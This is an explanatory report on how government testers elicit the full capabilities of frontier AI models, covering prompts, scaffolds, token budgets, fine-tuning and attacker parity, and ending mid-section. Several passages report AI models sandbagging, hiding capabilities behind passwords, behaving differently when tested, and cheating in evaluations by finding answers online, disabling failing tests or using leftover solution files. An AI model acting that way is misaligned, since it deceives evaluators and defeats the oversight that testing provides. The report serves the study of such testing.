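# Government capacity to elicit the full capabilities of frontier AI models

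## Capability elicitation and the government bodies that do it

Capability elicitation means getting the best performance a trained AI model can give on a task. Governments do this when they test advanced models for dangerous uses, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They want to know what a capable attacker could get out of the model, and its first response to a plain request doesn't reliably show this.

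A set of hacking exercises from 2024 illustrates the problem. They come from CyberSecEval 2, Meta's collection of security tests for large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and reply in text). In one group of tests, the model receives the source code of a small program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. The model has to write an input that exploits the flaw and makes the program print a score that normal use could not produce. Meta's researchers asked for the answer immediately, without letting the model reason in writing first. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 0.05 out of 1. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, did not retrain the model but gave it a tool for browsing the code, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger for watching the program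 run, and an automatic check on each proposed solution. Its score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

Several things changed between the two results, and the Project Zero figures make it possible to roughly separate their effects. Extra attempts alone did little. With Meta's prompt and twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20, all of it from partial solutions. The tools made most of the difference. They helped far less with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, which scored 0.19 on twenty attempts without them and 0.21 with them. This may not have been the older model's limit, because the prompt had never mentioned that the program contained a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the twenty-attempt score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72, and they expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too. A tester therefore cannot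 tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to elicit it.

These models are long out of date, but the same ambiguity affects their successors. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, or AISI in its own publications) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, but a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded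 a failure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

### Terms

A model's capability on a task is the best performance it can give, whether or not anyone has observed it. A test measures performance under particular conditions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with more or better elicitation. Elicitation effort is the skill, computing power, time, data and model access that a tester uses to close that gap.

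AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the main elicitation methods. The simplest is prompting, which means choosing the wording and documents the model receives. Testers also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The other methods are scaffolding, fine-tuning and breaking safeguards.

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Most scaffolds run in a loop. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as running a short script. The software runs the script and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or its budget runs out. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a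 UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. The summary then replaced the full record.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing power used to train it. Testers usually measure it in tokens. They can use it for one long attempt, which lets the model notice and fix its mistakes, or for many shorter attempts, one of which may succeed. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in one set of the institute's hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million.

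Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets. A trained model consists of weights, a very large collection of numbers, and fine-tuning is further training that changes them. For example, a tester might fine-tune a general model on questions and answers from the field being tested. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, keeps the weights and offers use through its own service. (The term "open-source" is stricter and implies that the developer has also released the code and training data.) Government testers with the necessary skill and computers can do anything to an open-weight model that an attacker could, but their work on a closed model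 depends on what the developer allows or the law requires.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They make capability harder to measure, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model would have done the task. Testers can try to break the safeguards, or the developer can supply a reduced-safeguard version, which is a copy of the model with refusals or filters weakened or removed.

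### How elicitation differs from other kinds of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, usually used to compare models. A fair comparison requires the same conditions for every model, but elicitation may require different ones, since the prompt or scaffold that works best for one model may work badly for another. McFadyen and colleagues put comparison first. They applied the same simple techniques to every model, and they describe the result as a lower bound on what such techniques can elicit. Elicitation can still use a benchmark's tasks, as the Project Zero experiment did with Meta's benchmark, but a benchmark score is evidence about the limits of a model only if someone has made a serious attempt to raise it.

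UK AISI has tried testing models in tiers. In the pilot scheme it described, staff first run quick automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, staff move on to manual elicitation tailored to the model, and in serious cases to several weeks of work with outside specialists or human volunteers. The institute has low confidence that the quick tests reach a model's most advanced capabilities, and a capability they miss may never trigger the deeper work that would find it. The institute lists such false negatives among its open scientific questions.

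Elicitation can also produce scores that are too high. If a tester refines a prompt or fine-tunes a model on the same tasks later used to score it, the score partly reflects practice on those tasks. The standard remedy is to use separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

Breaking safeguards is one step in elicitation when the tester has no reduced-safeguard version of the model, but testers also study safeguards in their own right. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards on certain malicious requests. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. These results show how well the safeguards hold, not how useful the model would be to an attacker who got past them. A model that has stopped refusing may still do the task badly,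 and it may do much better with a good scaffold.

Elicitation also differs from measuring what a model tends to do unprompted. UK AISI's work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, illustrates the difference. Some models could sandbag when testers told them to, but AISI found no evidence that any model released up to October 2025 did so spontaneously. Tests for misuse risk focus on a model's ability, because the attacker supplies the intention. UK AISI therefore directed Claude Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network and gave it the access to do so. A model's tendencies can still affect the results of capability tests, since a model that sandbagged would look weak even if the tester had done everything else right.

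### The government bodies

The UK government established the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models' skills in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, their ability to work autonomously and to evade human control, and their effects on society. It also tests developers' safeguards.

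The US Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names. It was announced as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 20 October the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) was using the centre's third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in a press release. "Super intelligence" here is the new official term for AI, regardless of how capable a system is. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations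 of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also assesses foreign systems, including checking them for hidden backdoors.

The director of the NSA, which collects signals intelligence and secures government systems, announced the agency's AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 (AP, *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center*, 2023). By October 2026 it had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists the centre's tasks as detecting and countering vulnerabilities in AI systems and developing and evaluating good security practice. This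 work is mostly about protecting AI systems, and only partly about measuring what they could do for an attacker.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA a larger role in capability testing. The order calls for a classified process to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models, and it lets the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It names the agency and its director but not the centre. Which part of the US government should lead such testing was disputed in 2026.

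The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024, within its directorate-general for digital policy. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate them for compliance with the act, and it can also evaluate the most capable models for risks large enough to affect the whole EU.

### State capacity

A mandate to test models does not by itself provide the means to test them well. Political scientists use the term "state capacity" for a government's ability to carry out its decisions with its own staff, money, information and authority. In an influential 1984 account, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a ruler's power to take decisions without bargaining with society from the state's "infrastructural" power to put decisions into effect across its territory. Executive Order 14409, for example, set a 60-day deadline for the classified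 testing process but relied on money that Congress had already appropriated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order left unclear what resources the technical work would have and which organisations should do it. The NSA may well have had the means already, but the order is not evidence that it did.

Government testers need to be able to elicit as much capability from a model as an attacker could. AISI acknowledged in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. Its later trends report still warned that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

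## How far measured capability depends on elicitation effort

To measure an elicitation gap, a tester scores the same model on the same tasks at two levels of effort and subtracts:

gap = score with more effort − score with less effort

The higher score is treated as the model's full capability, so if more effort would raise it further, the true gap is larger than the measured one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives an unusually clear example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 attempted six hacking tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

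The model's weights have to stay the same between the two scores, except where fine-tuning is itself the effort under study. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, that is, two saved versions of its weights from different points in development. The first finished the simulated network attack The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The later one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. That improvement isn't an elicitation gap, because Anthropic had changed the model. (With ten attempts each, some of the difference on The Last Ones could also be chance.)

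A model may also recognise a test and behave differently or underperform in it, and then even the higher score can be too low.

### UK AISI's tests of compute limits

The best recent evidence on effort concerns inference compute. In its July 2026 study of compute limits, AISI gave models large token budgets and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run gives a result for every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper supplies much of the data, give a run its final score *s* at budget *t* if it first reached *s* within *t* tokens, and zero otherwise. Averaging over all runs gives a curve of performance against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. The method assumes that a model would work the same way under a tighter limit, although a model that knew it had few tokens left might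 plan differently.

AISI used these curves to estimate each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 for the most capable models in the study, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. The evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for the exact increase. The 14-hour figure is probably imprecise. In May the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, and the institute reported then that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high for it to calculate horizons.

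The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A government that tracked progress at the lower budget would therefore have underestimated both how capable models were and how fast they were improving. AISI keeps the low limit in its long-running series so that it can compare old and new models, and it states that its results understate what models can do because of the limit and the simple scaffold.

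Results on the simulated networks show the same dependence over a longer task. AISI counted how many of the 32 steps of The Last Ones each model completed as it used more tokens. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint's curve, unlike the first's, flattened within the tested range, at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps. They counted a curve as flat if its recent slope was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, three of the five models they examined on this network were still improving, as were all ten models on AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks.

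### Comparing the methods

Elicitation effort includes more than tokens. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put the gains from many methods on one scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with computing power *C* and scored with a method applied, they estimated *C′*, the training compute that a model without the method would need to reach the same score. The gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several kinds of question. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

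| Method | Example in Davidson and colleagues | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffold | An agent that searches, remembers and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
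| Repeated attempts | A trained checker picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning | InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, nothing on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

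The paper relies on other groups' published scores rather than new experiments. It often gives only a lower bound and expresses little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 20 times the compute, since most of these methods help with a narrow range of tasks. The models are from 2023 or earlier, but the finding still holds that small additions to a finished model can be worth a large increase in training, at a much lower cost.

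The methods below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a hundred long attempts at a hard task can cost more than a small fine-tuning run.

### Prompts and settings

A better prompt helps mainly by removing misunderstandings. It tells the model what counts as success, what format to use and what it may assume. The Project Zero experiment showed how much a single missing fact can lower performance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning used to be a large part of prompting. Developers now train models to reason this way, so testers more often set how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

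NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI testing bodies, treats elicitation as a series of experiments. The tester changes one thing, records why, and keeps the result even if the change failed. The network suggests splitting the available tasks into three sets that share no items:

- a handful of tasks, perhaps two to five, for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings
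- 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at during tuning

These shares are rules of thumb. With a very large set of tasks, a much smaller share is enough for tuning.

The network also warns about faults unrelated to the prompt. Some companies may serve an open model with a shorter context window or with weights stored at lower precision, and either can reduce its performance. Testers who run a model on their own machines face the same risk, so before starting they should check that it roughly reproduces the developer's published scores.

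None of this takes much computing power, but it does require people who know the subject and will read the model's answers. A chemist may see that a prompt is ambiguous where a software engineer would attribute the poor answer to the model. AI systems can now propose and test prompts automatically, which saves labour but still requires a good set of tuning tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) calls the work "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

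### Scaffolds and tools

Tools raise performance largely because they let a model check its work. A model that can run code, for example, can use the error messages to correct it. Building a good scaffold is mostly software engineering, plus many hours of reading failed runs to find out whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure.

Measured gains from scaffolds have varied widely. AISI's trends report used SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, to compare the best agents, which had elaborate scaffolds, with the best models in a minimal scaffold. In late 2024 the elaborate scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the advantage then shrank. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not caught up with the newest models.

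METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) fits the first explanation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, normally uses two fairly simple scaffolds. One is a plain loop of action and result, and in the other a second copy of the model gives advice before each action. METR compared these with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither product outperformed METR's defaults, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

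*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that switching scaffolds changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In a capability test with a token limit, a wasteful scaffold reaches the limit sooner, and the tasks left unsolved look like a weakness in the model.

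A scaffold can also lower a model's measured performance. In one experiment, METR (2024) found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very basic agent, although all three used the same model. A tester who downloads a well-known scaffold has therefore not necessarily done much elicitation.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

Suppose a model solves a task on 2% of its tries and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is 0.98^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

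1 − 0.98^*k*

A model that fails at a task 98 times out of 100 can still be quite reliable for someone who is willing to keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). That chance passes 50% at 35 tries and reaches 99% at 228.

Pass@k is the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates are the main statistics the institute reports when it tests models before release.

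The calculation is useful to an attacker only if there is a way to identify the one good answer. An attacker who can't check the answers is not much better off with 100 than with one. In hacking, the attacker can often check by trying each exploit on the target. A plan for growing a virus is much harder to check, because doing so may take weeks of laboratory work.

The real gain is usually smaller than the formula predicts, because failures are correlated. If the model lacks a fact that a task requires, it will lack it on every try, so its success rate on that task is close to zero even if its average over many tasks is 2%. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model solves 10 on 20% of tries each and never solves the other 90. Its average success rate is still 2% per try, but after 100 tries at each task it will have solved about 10 tasks, whereas the formula predicts 87. Because 1 − (1 −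 *p*)^*k* is concave in *p*, 87% is the ceiling for any mixture of tasks with an average of 2%, and the model reaches it only when every task is equally hard. Changing the prompt or the tools between tries can help, because the failures may then have different causes.

McFadyen and colleagues observed something similar within single runs, where models often repeated the same wrong answer. They let models submit many answers, told them after each one whether it was right, and had a separate model end the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, 31% of runs ended because the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, the figures were 46% and 4%. More tokens would have done little to prevent most of those failures.

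Resubmission still helped on all five benchmarks the researchers tested this way, with gains ranging from 6 points on research-level mathematics to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback on correctness made the largest difference on the exam, where resubmitting added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 if it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a user without a checker would get, because the researchers gave credit for any correct answer in the run, and such a user could not have identified it. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

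The same paper compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved an average of 42% of questions with one long run and 61% with ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro the gain was smaller, from 67% to 70%, because a tenth of the budget was often too little to finish a repair. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did better with a single long run on the mathematics benchmark. A government that set its rules for repeated attempts a year ago may therefore be using its tokens inefficiently now.

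A faulty checker can overstate a model's capability by counting cheating as success. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NAAIMES lists typical forms, such as searching for the answers online, disabling a test that fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to find such a shortcut. Part of an apparent elicitation gap may therefore come from cheating that the checker missed, and the only way to find out is to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

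### Longer runs

A longer run helps only if the model can learn from its failed steps and the scaffold preserves enough of the history. Older models made poor use of longer runs. METR's GPT-4 agents in 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. When AISI and the AI security company Irregular tested newer models on hacking tasks, the models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual test settings allowed. The two organisations could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but older models gained less in the same kind of scaffold.

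How much longer runs help depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same scaffold on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The gains from extending the budget beyond the usual published level were:

| Benchmark | Usual published budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
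| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Results vary widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks showed small gains here, but AISI's study reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The results are compatible, because published software tests often already allow many millions of tokens, and most of the gain comes before that point. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work by running code or testing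 an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or absent. This is plausible, though McFadyen and colleagues point out that HealthBench scores might improve with a different scaffold.

AISI also estimated how many tokens hacking and software tasks need. For each of 289 tasks, it compared the number of tokens in the shortest successful run with the time a skilled human would need. The tokens required grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a human ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the sustained attacks that a security agency most wants to know about.

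Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use. Models may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a human did them, or they may be using more tokens on a job of the same size. AISI's relation between tokens and human time describes the first reason. It suggests that a budget of tens of millions of tokens for a 20-hour attack may be close to what the job requires, rather than brute force.

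For a fixed set of hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Gaining the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer help the model solve new tasks, and to predict the results of long runs from shorter, cheaper ones. Both efforts were still unfinished in July 2026.

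### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects examples of the task done well and trains the model to produce similar output. This can teach a model to use a tool correctly, to keep working through a long task, or to stop refusing. The tester needs specialists to write or select the examples, engineers who can run the training without damaging the model's other abilities, and either permission to fine-tune the model or access to its weights.

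METR's 2024 experiment still provides a useful estimate of how much this kind of training contributes. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold on 195 tasks, which included programming, fixing servers and answering research questions. The model solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and OpenAI's June 2023 release solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

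METR tentatively concluded that a developer's own training captures most of the easy gains. But it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through a limited OpenAI service, and it expected that substantial gains remained. In testing guidelines from the same month, METR set a minimum for elicitation that included fine-tuning for instructions and tool use, a command line, and some way to manage tasks too long for the model's memory. Developers of finished models now supply most of this themselves. The 2026 results on token budgets weaken METR's broader conclusion by showing that a competently trained model can still gain a great deal from effort spent after training.

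In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether elicitation could recover a capability that had been hidden on purpose. They trained "password-locked" models, which performed well if the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password. It even unlocked skills that the examples didn't cover, including some hidden behind other passwords. The method was less reliable without good examples, which is a serious limitation if no human is skilled enough to write examples that match the model's hidden ability.

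*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a different training method to make the hidden capabilities harder to recover. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. The study recommends fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it. Both studies used small models deliberately trained to hide capabilities, so they provide little evidence about how often real models conceal anything. They do show that a tester limited to prompts can miss a capability that a modest amount of training would reveal.

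### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model without worked examples. The model attempts many tasks, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. In Greenblatt's study, this method often recovered hidden capabilities when the researchers could score answers but had no worked examples.

The training process needs some successes to learn from. A 2% success rate provides some, but if the model never succeeds, the tester must first find easier tasks or better prompts. The checker matters even more than it does for repeated attempts, because the model learns to exploit any flaw in it. Few elicitation methods demand more of the tester, who needs many tasks with reliable automatic scoring, enough computing power to run thousands of attempts, and people who can keep the training stable.

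Few published figures show how much testers can improve a current frontier model with additional reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues' very large estimate for InstructGPT concerns following instructions, and it combines reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of building models, so the open question for testers is how much a narrow additional round, aimed at hacking or virology, would add to a model that has already had a great deal of general training. Anyone who holds the weights of an open model can run such a round.

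### Gains that come without a new base model

All these methods remain available after a government has finished its test. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, calls such improvements "non-model gains", meaning gains that don't depend on an advance in the underlying model, and sorts them by source.

Inference gains come from using more computing power on each task. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini when researchers had Qwen3-4B repeatedly combine its own candidate answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If this holds for dangerous tasks, a weaker model that anyone can download may do some of what a guarded model can do.

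Systems gains are improvements in capability that come from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues also point to a hacking scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. Others can copy a good scaffold with almost no effort, and a better base model may make the same scaffold more effective.

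Asset gains come from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software vulnerabilities or a government's own weapons expertise. These gains are hard to measure because the people who hold such assets seldom publish. The closest evidence in the paper is Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised training data can be worth a very large increase in training compute, but that finding came from published research, not secret data. A government's own agencies, and those of rival states, may therefore be able to get more from a model than the developer or a civilian tester could measure.

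Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers can't anticipate everything others will do with a model, and that a test before release becomes less informative as these gains grow, though they accept that the base model still matters. Many of the gains may be short-lived, because developers build successful prompts and scaffolds into the next model, as they did with step-by-step reasoning. But that takes months, and in the meantime an old test result may describe a weaker system than the one people are using. Testers can at least record the date, budget and scaffold with each score, and repeat the test when better methods appear.

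### Weak elicitation in published research

Governments that lack their own results may turn to academic studies, which often test models under poor conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, mostly for uses such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median shortfall was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

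The size of that shortfall is uncertain. Fewer than a fifth of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests, so most dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median shortfall was only 3.52 points. The findings on disclosure are more direct. Of the papers available in full that tested reasoning models, 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

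Gringras and Salahshoor call the overall problem a "publication elicitation gap". It is broader than the elicitation gap defined above, because it includes using old or cheap models as well as weak elicitation of a given model. They didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many negative findings would change.

Modest weaknesses in a test could compound. If nine aspects of the test, such as the model, the reasoning setting and the tools, each retained 95% of the best achievable performance, the combined result would be 63% of that best. At 90% each, it would be 39%. This calculation treats the nine aspects as independent, although in practice one can partly compensate for another.

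## What it means to match an attacker's effort

How much effort a capability test needs depends on which attacker the government has in mind. An amateur with a chatbot account will not get the same performance out of a model as a foreign intelligence service. Parity is the condition in which an evaluator's elicitation reaches at least what a specified attacker could reach. As an inequality, it is

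*E* + *m* ≥ *A*(*T*)

*E* is the evaluator's best score on tasks that stand in for the harmful ones. *A*(*T*) is the best score the named attacker could reach within a specified period *T*, with its staff, money and access to the model. The margin *m* is an allowance, stated in advance, for what the evaluator may have missed.

Suppose an institute tests a model's hacking skills with a lone professional attacker in mind, who has $10,000 to spend over the next twelve months. The highest score the institute gets from the model is 55%, and it states a margin of 15 points. It has parity if no such attacker can get the model above 70% during the year. The same test may fall well short of parity with a state service. The claim also lapses after twelve months unless someone renews it.

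The evaluator can measure *E* but has to estimate *A*(*T*), because nobody can observe it in advance. Estimates have to come from reported attacks, experiments in which a team works within the attacker's budget, and how quickly elicitation methods have improved in the past. Parity is therefore always a judgement, and a claim of parity that names no attacker and no period is too vague to check.

A government that matches the developer's own tests may still fall short of an attacker's effort, because the developer may have under-elicited its model or tested with a weaker attacker in mind. A government may also match the effort of amateur attackers while doing much less than the developer did.

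Parity is a standard for misuse only, where the evaluator has to consider just what human attackers could elicit. It does not require finding the model's absolute limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that current methods cannot find that limit, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything. This matters more for the risk that an AI system itself acts against its operators, since it might use abilities that no human tester had found. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), concludes that testers would then need to get close to the true limit, and that nobody yet knows how to justify a claim to have done so.

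### Attackers from amateurs to state services

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, provides the most useful scale of attackers. It defines five categories of "operational capacity" for groups that might try to steal a model. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation. The categories concern theft and do not specify which models a group can already use, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each budget could buy.

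| RAND category | Staff | Time | Money | Likely access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several days | $1,000 | Public services and smaller open-weight models |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One person, broadly capable, with some existing tools | Several weeks | $10,000 | The same, plus rented computers for fine-tuning |
| 3. Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Many accounts and heavily modified open-weight models; an insider may reach closed weights |
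| 4. Standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | All of these, and possibly stolen weights |
| 5. Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | Stolen weights, plus secret data and tools |

Even the lowest category assumes some skill, so a novice falls below the scale. The steps between categories are also uneven. An evaluator that could match a criminal syndicate's budget would have a thousandth of the budget of a top-priority state operation. Finally, the scale is about computer attacks, and for biological weapons, laboratory skill and materials would matter more than the number of security professionals.

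Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but think they may not match states. The upper limit of a state's ability is classified, so a civilian institute may not know what it has to match. They also point out that a skilled service has little reason to invest in elicitation unless the model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap enough to run at scale. In hacking, running cheap attacks at scale now looks realistic, given Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones.

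### What attackers have done, and what little money buys

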